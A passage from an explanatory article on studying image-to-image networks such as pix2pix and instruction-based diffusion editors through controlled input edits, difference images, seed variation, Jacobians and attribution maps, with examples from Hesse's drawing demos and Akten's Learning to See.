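# Probing image-to-image networks by comparing inputs and outputs

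## What image-to-image networks do and what it means to probe them

An image-to-image network is a neural network that takes an image and returns another image. Some colour black-and-white photographs, some turn street maps into aerial views, and recent ones change a photograph according to a written instruction. Because the input and output are both images, a person can study such a network without examining its internals, by drawing something, looking at the result, then changing one thing in the drawing and seeing how the result changes.

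Christopher Hesse's web demo edges2cats let visitors sketch a cat, for example as a round outline with two triangles for ears and two dots for eyes. The network adds fur and shading and returns something close to a photograph. The fur isn't specified in the drawing and comes from what the network learned from its training photographs. It may have learned some regularity about cats, such as that eyes sit below ears. Or it may only fill closed outlines with a fur-like texture, in which case it would also add fur to a sketched teapot. One drawing can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a second drawing, of the teapot or of a cat with an eye on its tail, might.

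### Training on pairs: pix2pix

Hesse built the demo on pix2pix, a method that Isola, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016). Training needs pairs of images, an input x and the desired output y, which are usually aligned. Pairs can be easy to make. For handbags, Isola and colleagues ran an edge detector over 137,000 product photographs, then used the traced edges as x and the photographs as y. Networks trained on traced edges also worked on hand-drawn sketches, although the training data contained none. For building façades, Isola and colleagues had only 400 pairs, and training took less than two hours on one graphics card. CycleGAN, a later method, doesn't need pairs.

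Pix2pix trains two networks. The generator, G, makes the picture. Its first eight layers each halve the width and height of the input, reducing an image of 256 by 256 pixels to a single position holding 512 numbers. A mirrored stack of layers then expands this back to full size. Without other connections, everything the output needs would have to pass through this bottleneck in the middle. Pix2pix therefore adds skip connections, which copy the output of layer i directly to layer n − i, where n is the total number of layers. Information such as the position of a line can then reach the output without passing through the bottleneck. This architecture is called a U-Net.

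To measure the effect of skip connections, Isola and colleagues generated street photographs from label maps, which mark each pixel as road, car, building and so on. They then ran a recognition network trained on real street photographs over the results. It recovered the right label for 55% of pixels when the generating network had skip connections and 29% when it did not.

An edge in the output cat that lies exactly on a drawn line is weak evidence of what the network has learned about cats, because the network has a direct route for copying the line. The fur that the network adds between the lines is better evidence.

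The discriminator, D, works only during training. It receives the input x together with a candidate output. For each patch of 70 by 70 pixels, it estimates whether the candidate is the real photograph or the generator's product, and its score is the average over all patches. On the street-scene test, label accuracy was 39% when the discriminator scored single pixels, 66% when it scored 70 by 70 patches, and 42% when it scored the whole image at once. A discriminator that scores patches cannot penalise a mismatch between regions further apart than a patch, so a generated cat can have convincing fur everywhere but a badly put together body.

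The full training objective is:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y) + \log(1 - D(x,\hat{y})) + \lambda\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert_1\big], \qquad \hat{y} = G(x,z)$$

- x is the input image, y is the real image paired with it, and z is random noise.
- ŷ, short for G(x, z), is the picture the generator makes from x.
- D(x, y) and D(x, ŷ) are the discriminator's estimates, between 0 and 1, that the image shown beside x is real.
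- 𝔼 stands for the average over the training examples and the noise.
- ‖y − ŷ‖₁ is the pixel difference: the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values, added up.
- λ is the weight of the pixel difference. Isola and colleagues set it to 100.
- "min" and "max" describe a contest. Training adjusts D to make the expression large and G to make it small, and G* is the generator that comes out.

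The two terms with logarithms form the adversarial term, which rewards output that looks real next to this particular input. The pixel difference rewards output close to the photograph paired with that input. Isola and colleagues trained networks with parts of the objective missing, and the results explain much of what a user later sees. With the pixel difference alone, the pictures were blurred and greyish. Where the input does not determine a colour, the median of the plausible colours minimises the absolute difference, and that median tends to be dull. With the adversarial term alone, the pictures were sharp but sometimes contained artefacts. When the discriminator was not given x and there was no pixel difference, the generator collapsed into making nearly the same picture whatever the input. Label accuracy on the street scenes was 42% for the pixel difference alone, 57% for the adversarial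 term alone, 22% for the collapsed version and 66% for the full objective, against 80% for real photographs.

The noise z had little effect on the output. The generator learned to ignore noise in its input, so Isola and colleagues supplied the noise as dropout, which switches off random units inside the network, but the outputs still varied only slightly. They considered this a shortcoming, since many different cats would fit the same sketch and the network shows only one. It makes probing easier, though, because if a pix2pix output changes noticeably between two drawings, the difference between the drawings is almost certainly the reason.

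### Image editors

An image editor of 2026 takes a picture x and a text instruction p and produces y = G(x, p). *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models have dominated the field since 2022, with transformers and combinations with language models joining later. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software mixes random noise of varying strength into a compressed version of an image, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make an edit, the model usually starts from noise and removes it over a series of steps, each guided by the source image and the instruction. The training data are far broader than anything pix2pix had. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (Xiaohongshu's Super Intelligence Team, 2026) describes collecting 1.6 billion samples for one editor, 700 million of them editing pairs, and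 keeping more than 100 million after filtering, compared with 400 for the façade network.

These differences change what a probe has to control for. A diffusion model that starts from fresh noise can return a different picture each time for the same input, so a comparison needs either the same noise in both runs or many runs. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026) fixed the random seed throughout their tests in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*. The instruction also affects the output. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presents a Sketch feature that turns a drawing into a finished image, as in the sketched cat example. If the user also types "cat", the fur may come more from the word than from the drawing. To learn how the network interprets the lines, the user has to keep the instruction p fixed and change only the drawing x.

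Outsiders often have access only to a commercial image editor's outputs. The table of models in *Shedding Light* (2026), a benchmark of how image generators handle lighting, lists no parameter count for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and no architecture for Adobe's Firefly Image Model 5.

### Behavioural probes, learned semantics and priors

A behavioural probe is an input chosen to learn about a network from its output alone, without reading its weights (the numbers that training sets) or its activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input). The cat with an eye on its tail is an example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the general approach, behavioural interpretability, as the study of a model f through pairs (x, f(x)), with x drawn from a finite test set.

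Learned semantics are the regularities a network has learned about which things appear where and how they look, as far as they affect its output. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, for example, Li and Chu (2026) told an image editor to change the name on a shop sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore". The editor did so, but it also changed "Old Wang Special Noodles" to "Xinhua Special Noodles" on a menu elsewhere in the picture. It seems to have learned that a shop's name also appears on its menu.

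Li and Chu go further and treat such changes as evidence of "genuine world understanding". They report that across 200 images, 40% to 58% of the unrequested changes were semantically related to the edit, however far away they were. They counted a region as related if its similarity to the edited text, as measured by the image model CLIP, exceeded 0.80. But any two crops of text score about 0.78, and 0.80 is roughly the median of all the scores, so about half of the changed regions would pass even if the editor had chosen them at random. This makes the percentage less persuasive than the noodle menu example.

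A network's prior is what it tends to produce when the input leaves the answer open. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the data. Its use here is looser, since an input nearly always settles something. In one street scene from the pix2pix experiments, the label map marked a bus but gave no colour. The network trained on pixel difference alone painted the bus grey, while a network that also had a discriminator judging single pixels painted it red. Both networks had the same task and training photographs, so a prior reflects the training objective as well as the photographs. The grey bus therefore doesn't show that the training set was full of grey buses.

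In interpretability research, "probing" usually means studying a model's activations rather than comparing its inputs and outputs. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a method in which a researcher runs a trained model f on many inputs, records the activations f_l(x) at some layer l, and trains a small classifier g to predict a property z from them. For the cat generator, z might be whether the animal faces left. If g does well, the activations contain that information, but the generator may not use it, which Belinkov identifies as a main limitation of the method.

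A behavioural probe has roughly the opposite weakness, because it misses any information in the network that doesn't affect the output. The two methods can disagree about the same model. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found this for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images in words. The test images came from photographs in which an editor had removed an essential part of an object. Asked about the part, the model wrongly reported it as visible in 69% of the edited images. Yet a linear classifier on the model's activations, given one edited image and one original, would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. The activations therefore held a difference that the answers mostly failed to show. The classifier may have picked up traces of the editing instead of the absence of the part, so the result does not prove that the model registered the absence and failed to report it.

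### What a picture adds to a label

Most early work on explaining vision networks concerned classifiers, which return a label. In *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, Choo and Liu (2018) point out that a classification problem has one simple answer per input, while generating or translating an image allows many, which leaves a user room to steer the result. An image also gives an observer more to examine than a label does. A choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about ten bits of information, while the pix2pix generator returns 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each). That count overstates how much information the generator's output contains, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other and many details are copied from the input.

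Where information appears in the output image probably matters more than how much there is. A classifier given the sketch returns "cat" without showing which lines led to that answer. The generator's picture shows which dot became an eye, where the fur stops and whether the tail belongs to the body or the background. If the network has mistaken the left ear for background, the error appears at that spot in the picture. Liu and colleagues make the related argument that an image editor has to infer where objects end, how surfaces lie in space and what stands in front of what in order to change one object and leave the rest of a scene coherent. Some of that inference should then be visible in the edited picture.

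Even so, an output only shows what the network did with that input. A network that produces a good cat from one sketch may not do so from the next. Isola and colleagues list sparse and unusual inputs among the common causes of failure, and a quick doodle is often both. Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If the cat comes back without whiskers, the network may be unable to produce them, or it may produce them if the user draws the muzzle a little larger. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They also note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute them in radically different ways, so finding a dependable pattern in the pictures does not reveal the mechanism behind it.

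## Changing the input by hand and comparing the outputs

### Hesse's four drawing demos

Edges2cats is one of four drawing demos in Hesse's *Image-to-Image Demo* (2017). The other three produce building façades, shoes and handbags. Each demo has its own pix2pix network and runs in the visitor's browser. Hesse remarks briefly on how each network responded to drawings, and most of his observations have more than one possible explanation.

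Hesse trained the cat network on about 2,000 stock photographs and the edges an automatic detector had traced from them. The outputs were cat-coloured, but some had "nightmare faces", and the eyes were especially poor. Hesse partly blamed the training pairs. The detector often missed the cat's eyes, so many pairs matched a drawing without eyes to a photograph with eyes and gave the network no example of a drawn dot becoming an eye.

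That is plausible, but the drawings alone don't establish it. Two thousand photographs is a small training set, and the network may draw paws just as badly. Hesse also suspected that people notice errors more easily in an animal, particularly around the eyes. If so, the eyes may be no worse than the rest of the picture. Someone could test this by tracing the missing eyes by hand and retraining the network on the same photographs. If the eyes improved and the paws did not, the edge detector would be the likely cause.

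*Fun with a neural net that transforms line drawings to cats*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes a test similar to the sketched teapot. The blogger drew a rooster and got back a bright-eyed cat with a furry crest on its head. So the network doesn't need a cat's outline to produce fur, and since it also produced eyes, it does more than fill outlines. The blogger picked the pictures for their humour, so they show what can happen but not how often.

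For the façades, visitors paint coloured rectangles that stand for walls, windows and other parts of a building. Hesse found that the network seemed to handle large empty areas poorly, but often gave reasonable results once the wall had enough windows. Perhaps the 400 training façades included few blank walls. Another possible cause is normalisation, in which pix2pix rescales the numbers in most of its layers by their average and spread. Isola and colleagues computed these from the test images themselves, even when making a single picture. If most of a picture is uniform, the spread may be very small, and dividing by it could turn slight irregularities into visible marks. To help tell these causes apart, a visitor could paint one window in a far corner and leave the rest of the wall empty. If the empty part improved, a shortage of blank training walls would be a less convincing explanation.

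The shoe network learned from about 50,000 product pictures from the retailer Zappos. Hesse reported that it seemed to work better on drawings that looked three-dimensional, and noted that it had trained on real objects. But drawings with depth usually also have more lines, and pix2pix is prone to artefacts where the input is sparse, so the extra lines might explain the better results. Testing a flat drawing of a shoe covered in stripes, which has many lines but no depth, could help separate the two explanations.

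When Hesse drew a shoe for the handbag network, which was trained on 137,000 pictures from Amazon, it returned "a very oddly textured shoe". The outline evidently came from the drawing, and the surface from what the network had learned. The network may still have learned something about the shape of handbags, because its skip connections can carry a drawn outline to the output either way. The texture might be handbag leather on an unfamiliar shape, or the kind of artefact that any unusual input produces.

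The software is another possible cause of faults in all four demos. Hesse had rewritten pix2pix for another programming framework. He explained in *Image-to-Image Translation in Tensorflow* (2017) that he lacked the computing power to check the new version on anything but the façades. A fault in the cat demo could come from the rewritten code rather than the method.

### A procedure for testing a guess

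Each of these explanations predicts what another drawing, or another round of training, would produce. Drawings are much cheaper, and a user can work through them in five steps:

1. State a guess that could turn out to be wrong. "The network understands eyes" is too vague. "The network turns a small dark dot into an eye if the dot is inside the head, and not otherwise" makes a prediction about every dot.
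2. Change one thing. Take a sketch of a cat with one eye and add a dot where the other eye would be.
3. Hold the rest fixed. Copy the file instead of redrawing the cat, since a redrawn outline differs from the original all the way round. Keep the instruction, the image size and the settings the same.
4. Compare the two outputs with each other. Comparing one output with a mental picture of a cat mixes up the effect of the dot with everything else that is odd about the result.
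5. Try a case that could refute the guess. Put the dot on the tail. If an eye appears there, the guess is wrong.

The fifth step is the easiest to leave out. If a user places ten dots on heads and gets ten eyes, the results fit the guess that a dot on a head becomes an eye, but they fit "any dot becomes an eye" equally well. The user can distinguish the two guesses only by placing a dot somewhere other than on a head.

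It is difficult to change only one thing in an input. A dot that adds an eye to a drawing also adds dark pixels and a small closed shape, and the network may respond to those instead. A second edit can serve as a control if it has about the same size and darkness but doesn't represent an eye, such as a short squiggle in the same place. *What Generation Knows* (2026) describes an automatic version of this control for photographs. The software finds the region where a meaningful edit changed the pixels most, then alters the original photograph only in that region, by the same overall amount, without moving, deforming or redrawing the subject. If a model responds to the meaningful edit but not to the matched one, the amount of pixel change can't explain the difference.

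The wording of an instruction needs a similar check. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026), a benchmark of precise image edits, includes 169 cases in which the editor has to move something. Restating the distance as a percentage of the picture's size changed the average score by less than half a point for both editors tested. Wording therefore had little effect there, but that may not hold for other requests.

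### The difference image

Two outputs can look alike and still differ, or differ in so many places that the eye settles on the most striking one. Subtracting one from the other avoids both problems. If x is the original input and d is the change the user made to it, the difference image is

$$D = G(x+d) - G(x)$$

where G(x) is the network's output for x. (This D is a picture and has nothing to do with pix2pix's discriminator.) The subtraction is done pixel by pixel. Where D is zero, the edit had no effect. Where D is large, the edit changed the output, however far that place is from the edit itself.

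For the added eye, D might contain a single bright patch at the new dot, which would mean that the dot affected only the output near it. A second patch at the existing eye would mean that the output there depends on both dots, perhaps because the network makes the eyes match in colour. A faint change over the whole cat would suggest a broader effect, such as a shift in overall brightness.

Subtracting one image from another works badly when things move. In *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) wanted to transfer a user's edit from a generated picture of a shoe to a real photograph. They first added the difference between the generated shoe before and after the edit to the photograph. This created new artefacts because the two pictures weren't aligned, so they instead estimated how each part had moved and changed colour. Probes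 that subtract images have the same problem. If a 100-pixel edge between black and white shifts sideways by one pixel, 100 pixels in the difference image take the maximum value of 255. Fur consists almost entirely of fine edges, so a cat that moves by one pixel can produce a bright difference image even though nobody would notice the movement.

### Subtracting the change between identical runs

With pix2pix and diffusion models, some of the difference image would be there even without the edit, because their outputs vary between runs on the same input. In pix2pix, the variation is slight and comes from dropout, which stays on after training and affects half of the units in three layers of the generator. These layers work on grids of at most 8 by 8 positions, so each unit influences an area at least 32 pixels wide, and the variation may look like a broad change in shade rather than fine speckle.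 Diffusion models vary more because they start from random noise.

The size of that part can change the conclusion. Suppose a user has a 256 by 256 pixel sketch of a cat with one eye and adds a second eye inside a 40 by 40 pixel box. The user runs the network twice on the original sketch and once on the edited one. The user then converts the outputs to grey values from 0 to 255, takes the absolute difference at each pixel, and adds up the differences inside and outside the box.

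| Comparison | Inside the box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Edited sketch against original sketch | 64,000 | 192,000 |
| Original sketch, run twice | 3,000 | 160,000 |
| Remainder after subtraction | 61,000 | 32,000 |

In the first row, 75% of the change lies outside the box. The box covers only 1,600 of the 65,536 pixels, so the 192,000 grey levels of change outside it average 3 per pixel, which is hard to see. The two identical runs already differ by 2.5 per pixel. After subtracting that difference, 34% of the remaining change is outside the box. Without the subtraction, the user might conclude that one eye affects the whole cat.

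Even the remaining 32,000 may not come from the edit, because one pair of identical runs doesn't show how much such pairs vary. An outside total of 192,000 would stand out clearly if ten pairs gave totals between 150,000 and 170,000, but not if they ranged from 120,000 to 200,000.

If the squiggle left 26,000 outside the box after the same subtraction, most of the 32,000 would be a response to any new mark in that place, and only about 6,000 would depend on the mark being an eye. Normalisation could produce such a general response in pix2pix, since a new mark changes the averages the network uses to rescale the rest of the picture. Repeating the original run can't reveal this effect, because it occurs only when the input changes.

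Subtracting absolute differences is also only approximate. Suppose that the edit makes a pixel 3 levels brighter, while the difference between two runs is either +4 or −4 by chance. The observed difference is then 7 or −1, with an average size of 4. Subtracting the random average of 4 leaves zero, and the real effect disappears. Squared differences don't have this fault. The average square is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, and subtracting 16 leaves 9, the square of 3. In general, if a and a′ are outputs for the original input, b and b′ are outputs for the edited one, and all four runs use independent noise, then at each pixel

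$$(\text{change in the average output})^2 = \mathbb{E}[(b-a)^2] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(a-a')^2] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(b-b')^2]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over many runs. The formula needs repeated runs of the edited input as well, because the edit may make the output more or less variable.

Fixing the random seed is simpler where the software allows it, because repeated runs on the same input then give identical or nearly identical outputs. But the difference image applies only to that seed. With another seed, adding the second eye might change the cat's fur instead of its first eye, so the user should still try several seeds.

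*Beyond Plausibility* compares results from four seeds in two current editors, FireRed-Edit and FLUX.2-dev, using the same 94 cases and otherwise identical settings. FireRed-Edit's average score ranged from 22.2 to 24.1, and FLUX.2-dev's from 16.5 to 19.8. FireRed-Edit scored higher every time, so the ranking didn't depend on the seed. But FLUX.2-dev's highest average was a fifth above its lowest. Single pictures probably vary more, since averaging cancels out some of the randomness.

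### How far edits spread in image editors

Li and Chu measured how much five editors changed photographs outside the edit box by comparing each edited picture with the original. They converted both to grey, blurred them slightly to suppress compression noise, and marked every pixel outside the box that had changed by more than 15 levels out of 255. They then discarded patches smaller than 100 pixels. The share of pixels that changed outside the box ranged from 3.5% for Qwen-2511 to 11.5% for Nano Banana. Seedream 4.5 had a similar share, 11.1%, but its changes were more fragmented, with an average of 241 separate patches per picture compared with 89 for Nano Banana.

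Li and Chu do not report repeating any runs or asking the editor to change nothing. An editor that redraws the whole picture may alter some pixels regardless of the instruction, and the percentages include those changes. The threshold of 15 removes some of them, but it would also remove the faint change of 3 levels in the invented example.

Li and Chu also found that spread falls with distance. For Nano Banana, the density of changed area at a distance of five to ten times the edit box's diagonal was 0.5% of the density close to the box. Part of this fall may come from the calculation. They divided the changed area in each ring around the box by the area of the full ring, but a wide ring extends beyond the picture, where nothing can change. Dividing by only the area inside the picture would be fairer, and the decline would probably remain but be less steep.

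A rectangular box is a crude boundary for most objects. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a segmentation model, SAM 2, to outline the object named in the instruction, then averages the absolute difference between the two pictures over all pixels outside the outline. The paper cautions that this average depends on the quality of the outline and the alignment of the pictures, and that it doesn't measure whether a change makes sense. For example, removing a lamp should also remove its shadow, but any part of that change outside the outline counts as an error.

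Pixel arithmetic still has an advantage over a score from another model. The same paper tested an automatic consistency score on simple computer-generated scenes, and the score varied even though every requested object had changed colour and nothing else had changed.

### Small changes and the Jacobian

When the change d is very small, the difference image has a close link to calculus. The Jacobian J of a network at an input x is a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output number i changes when input number j changes:

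$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial G_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad D \approx J\,d \quad \text{for small } d$$

If a user brightens a single input value j by a small amount ε and divides the difference image by ε, the result is approximately column j of the Jacobian, which shows where in the output that value has an influence. A row shows every input value that influences one point in the output. The pix2pix generator takes 196,608 numbers and returns as many, so its full Jacobian has about 39 billion entries. A difference image requires two runs and gives one combination of columns, determined by the user's edit.

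A drawn eye is not a small change, since it takes pixels from white to black. The approximation may then fail badly, and a user can check it by drawing the eye in pale grey at half strength. If the difference image doesn't halve, the response isn't linear. For a change of any size, D equals the average of the Jacobian along the way from x to x + d, multiplied by d:

$$D = \left(\int_0^1 J(x+\alpha d)\,d\alpha\right) d$$

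Here α runs from 0, the original sketch, to 1, the sketch with the full eye, and the random noise stays the same throughout. (The dα marks the variable of integration, while the d outside the brackets is the edit.) The sensitivities at x alone may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a drawn edit. For example, a very pale dot might have no effect while a darker one produces an eye. The Jacobian at the original sketch would then be near zero at that spot.

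For one family of networks, multiplying the input by the Jacobian gives the whole output, not only changes in it. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) studied networks that remove noise from photographs. In each of many layers, these networks multiply their input by weights, add constants, and set negative values to zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the calculation reduces to one multiplication and one addition, f(y) = A y + b, where y is the noisy picture and A is the Jacobian at y. Mohan and colleagues removed the added constants from every layer, which made b zero, so f(y) = A y exactly.

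Each row of A then lists the weights with which the network averages the noisy pixels to get one clean pixel. In the examples Mohan and colleagues showed, the weights added up to one. On a smooth surface they spread over a wide area, and next to an edge they stayed on one side of it, so the network removed noise without blurring the edge. The averaging area grew as the picture got noisier. For ten test pictures of 40 by 40 pixels, most of the 1,600 independent patterns that a picture can contain had almost no effect on the output, and the rest resembled features of the clean picture.

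Mohan and colleagues called these interpretations "very local". A small change in the input can alter which units are at zero, and then a different A applies. The method describes only what the network did with one picture and gives no general rule for others. Any single difference image has the same limit.

### Tracing an output patch back to the input

A difference image shows where the output changes when the input is changed. In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) worked from the output back to the input. Super-resolution networks enlarge a small picture and fill in the missing detail. Gu and Dong chose a 16-by-16-pixel patch of the enlarged picture and calculated which input pixels its detail depended on.

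The most direct way would be to take the sensitivity of the patch to each input pixel. Those sensitivities are often tiny even for important pixels, because once the network has found enough evidence for a stripe, a little more makes no difference. Gu and Dong therefore started from a blurred copy of the input, sharpened it gradually until it matched the original, and added up the sensitivities along the way:

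$$\mathrm{LAM}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(F(\gamma(\alpha)))}{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}\;\frac{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}{\partial \alpha}\;d\alpha$$

- F is the super-resolution network, and M measures the amount of edge and texture in the chosen patch of its output.
- γ(α) is the input at stage α, from fully blurred at 0 to the original at 1.
- LAM, short for local attribution map, gives the share that belongs to input pixel i.

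The shares add up to M for the original input minus M for the blurred one, so the map divides a difference between two outputs among the input pixels. The map also depends on the starting point. When Gu and Dong started from a black picture, which is common for classifiers, the path mostly changed brightness and was poorly suited to their question.

They used the maps to check how much of its receptive field a network uses. The receptive field is the area of the input that could affect one output pixel, given how the layers connect. Their diffusion index measures how evenly the shares spread over the input, and is higher when more pixels contribute. EDSR, with a receptive field of 75 by 75 pixels, had an index of 3.0. RRDBNet, whose field of 703 by 703 pixels was larger than the test pictures, had an index of 13.4. RFDN can also use the whole picture, but its index was no higher, at 13.2.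 For a drawing demo, this means the architecture only sets an upper limit on how far an edit can spread.

Across 48 networks, the index and the quality of enlargement had a correlation above 0.8. Larger networks tend to use more pixels and to enlarge pictures better, so this doesn't show that using more pixels causes the improvement. EDSR and RRDBNet reached the same accuracy despite very different indices. Gu and Dong selected 150 difficult pictures on which the networks disagreed, so the correlation may be weaker on ordinary ones. They found that the networks used distant pixels mainly for regular stripes and grids, and made little use of the content of pictures of people and animals.

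Making a local attribution map requires access to the network's weights, because the software has to calculate sensitivities through every layer. A visitor to a web demo can't make one, but can approximate it by erasing one part of the input at a time and recording how much the chosen patch of the output changes.

### Sensitivity in diffusion models

Researchers have recently applied the same analysis to diffusion models, usually to a single step in which the network estimates the clean picture from a noisy one. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) mapped how sensitive one output pixel was to every input pixel in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With very little noise, the output pixel depended almost entirely on the input pixel in the same place. With more noise, it depended on a larger area, as in the denoisers of Mohan and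 colleagues.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that this locality comes from the training pictures rather than from the architecture, whose convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels. They compared trained networks with the best possible linear denoiser, a fixed filter calculated from the correlations between pixels in the training set. The filter had similar patterns of sensitivity. These were local on CIFAR-10, but on centred portraits of faces they extended over long distances, for instance from one eye to the other. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) cites another result from the same work, that altering the pixel statistics of the training set too slightly for anyone to see changed the sensitivities that a network learned.

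For the sketch with the added eye, a second patch at the other eye in the difference image could mean that the network has learned that cats have matching eyes. A linear filter that doesn't detect eyes could also link the two places if the faces in the training photographs are all in the same position. Moving the whole cat to a corner of the canvas would help distinguish these cases. A filter tied to fixed positions would keep linking the original positions, while a network that has learned about faces should link the eyes wherever they are.

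Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, computed sensitivities from pairs of outputs, without calculating gradients. They added a pattern v, scaled by a number δ, to the noisy input x and used

$$J v \approx \frac{f(x+\delta v) - f(x)}{\delta}$$

which is a difference image divided by the size of the change. They started from ten random patterns, replaced each with the difference image it produced, rescaled the results and kept them distinct from one another, and repeated this ten times. The patterns gradually turned into those that the network amplifies most.

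Graikos and colleagues applied this to three models trained on the same photographs. The models removed noise with nearly equal accuracy, but the ones that generated better pictures amplified their strongest patterns more. Training a model to respond more strongly to those patterns also improved its pictures, so the link isn't only a side effect of model size. A large difference image is therefore not a fault in itself, since the same small change may have more effect in a better generator.

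*JaRS* (2026) sums each row of the Jacobian, which shows how one output value responds when every input value rises by the same small amount. In ordinary parts of a picture, at medium noise, the network behaves like an average whose weights add up to one, so the output rises by about as much as the input. The paper uses these sums to locate regions that a model has memorised from its training pictures.

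These studies need access to the noisy intermediate picture, which users of commercial editors don't have. They also examine one step at a time, whereas an editor produces its output over many steps. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) works out how a small disturbance at one step passes through the rest. Each later step can strengthen it, weaken it or change its direction, and the disturbances from all the steps add up in the final picture. An edit can therefore spread across a picture over many steps even if each step only connects nearby pixels. Measuring how far it spreads in a finished picture requires running the whole editor with and without the edit.

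## Giving the same input to networks trained on different images

Changing a drawing shows how one network responds, but not why it responds that way. The fur colour it gives a sketched cat could come from the training photographs, the architecture or the training objective. To test the effect of the photographs, an experimenter can give the same sketch to two networks trained on different photographs. Suppose one network was trained on 2,000 photographs of tabby cats and the other on 2,000 photographs of black cats. If the first network produces a striped cat and the second a plain black one, the photographs are the likely cause, provided nothing else differed between the networks.

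### What else has to stay the same

Both networks need the same architecture, training objective, number of images and number of training steps. The software also has to prepare both sets of images the same way and process the sketch identically for both networks. Hesse's drawing demos don't meet these conditions, because the handbag network learned from far more pictures than the shoe network. If the two networks gave the same sketch different surfaces, the cause could be the subject of the pictures or the number of them.

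Chance is harder to remove. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two networks trained on the same photographs won't be identical. Using the same random seed for both sets doesn't solve this, since different photographs send training along a different path anyway. The experimenter can instead measure the effect of chance, as with repeated runs of a single network:

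$$\text{between sets: } |G_{A,s}(x) - G_{B,s}(x)| \qquad\qquad \text{within a set: } |G_{A,s}(x) - G_{A,s'}(x)|$$

Here G with subscripts A and s is the network trained on image set A with seed s, B is the other image set, and s′ is a second seed. If two tabby networks differ as much as a tabby network and a black-cat network do, the comparison doesn't show that the photographs had an effect. Several seeds for each set would give a better estimate than one pair.

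A clear difference between the outputs can still be traced only to the training set as a whole. If most of the tabbies sat on lawns and most of the black cats on sofas, a greenish tint in the first network's output would come from the lawns rather than the cats.

### *Learning to See*

Memo Akten's installation *Learning to See* lets gallery visitors make this kind of comparison. A camera points down at a table covered with cables, cloth and other everyday objects, and a projection shows the camera's picture beside a network's version of it. The output changes as visitors move the objects. Every 30 seconds the software switches between networks trained on images of waves, fire, clouds, flowers and deep space, so an untouched, crumpled cloth can look like waves in the output and then like fire.

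Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson (2020), in *Learning to See*, describe how they trained the networks, which they based on pix2pix. They supplied only the target pictures, and the software made an input from each target during training:

1. It scales the picture to between 100% and 130% of the output size, cuts out a random piece of the output size, and may flip it.
2. It converts a copy of the piece to grey.
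3. It shrinks the grey copy 24-fold by averaging, then enlarges it to its original size with smooth interpolation. This leaves a heavy blur.
4. It changes the brightness at random by up to 20% and the contrast by up to 15%.

The network learns to recover the sharp colour piece from the blurred grey one. Training ran for 500,000 iterations of four pieces each, or two million pieces in total. With 5,000 to 10,000 images in a set, each image came up about 200 to 400 times, with a different crop and settings each time. In the gallery, the software also turns the camera picture grey and blurs it. A cloth on a table then resembles a blurred photograph of the sea closely enough that the network produces waves.

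Because every network receives inputs made in nearly the same way, the comparison is fairer than one between Hesse's demos. One difference remains in how the training pictures were prepared. Akten's doctoral thesis, *Deep Visual Instruments* (2021), explains that the software could flip most pictures only from left to right, since seas and fires have a top and a bottom, but could also turn the deep-space pictures upside down or rotate them by a quarter turn. If a visitor turned the table's contents upside down and only the waves network responded differently, these rotations might be the reason, though they can't explain why one network produces images of water and another produces images of stars.

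The operator can also change the input's light levels with a setting called norm_high, which runs from 0 to 255. When it is low, the deep-space network fills the picture with distant galaxies and puts larger, brighter ones in the lighter areas. As the operator raises it, clouds of gas, or nebulae, gradually appear. Brightening the finished output would only have made the same galaxies brighter, so the change in content suggests that the network has learned which things tend to be dark and which tend to be bright in its training pictures.

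Akten examined this more closely by freezing one camera frame and feeding it to the waves, fire, clouds and deep-space networks, changing only how the input was processed. Darkening the input had a different effect in each network, in keeping with its training pictures. It left less foam on the waves, weaker fire, thinner clouds and sparser nebulae. These effects were judged by eye.

The pictures in a training set may also differ from what they depict. Akten points out that engineers, scientists and artists assemble and colour the Hubble Space Telescope's images. What the network has learned about nebulae therefore includes how people choose to present them.

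### How much the blurred input leaves open

For example, shrinking a 240 by 240 pixel picture 24-fold leaves 10 by 10 grey values, or 100 numbers. Enlarging it again adds no information, so the network has to produce 240 × 240 × 3 = 172,800 colour values from those 100 numbers, or 1,728 for each grey value.

Each grey value is an average over a block of 24 by 24 pixels. Before the random changes of brightness and contrast, the value for block k is

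$$m_k = \frac{1}{576}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{block } k}\left(0.30\,R_p + 0.59\,G_p + 0.11\,B_p\right)$$

- p runs over the 576 pixels in the block.
- R, G and B are the red, green and blue values of a pixel. The weights are the usual ones for converting colour to grey.

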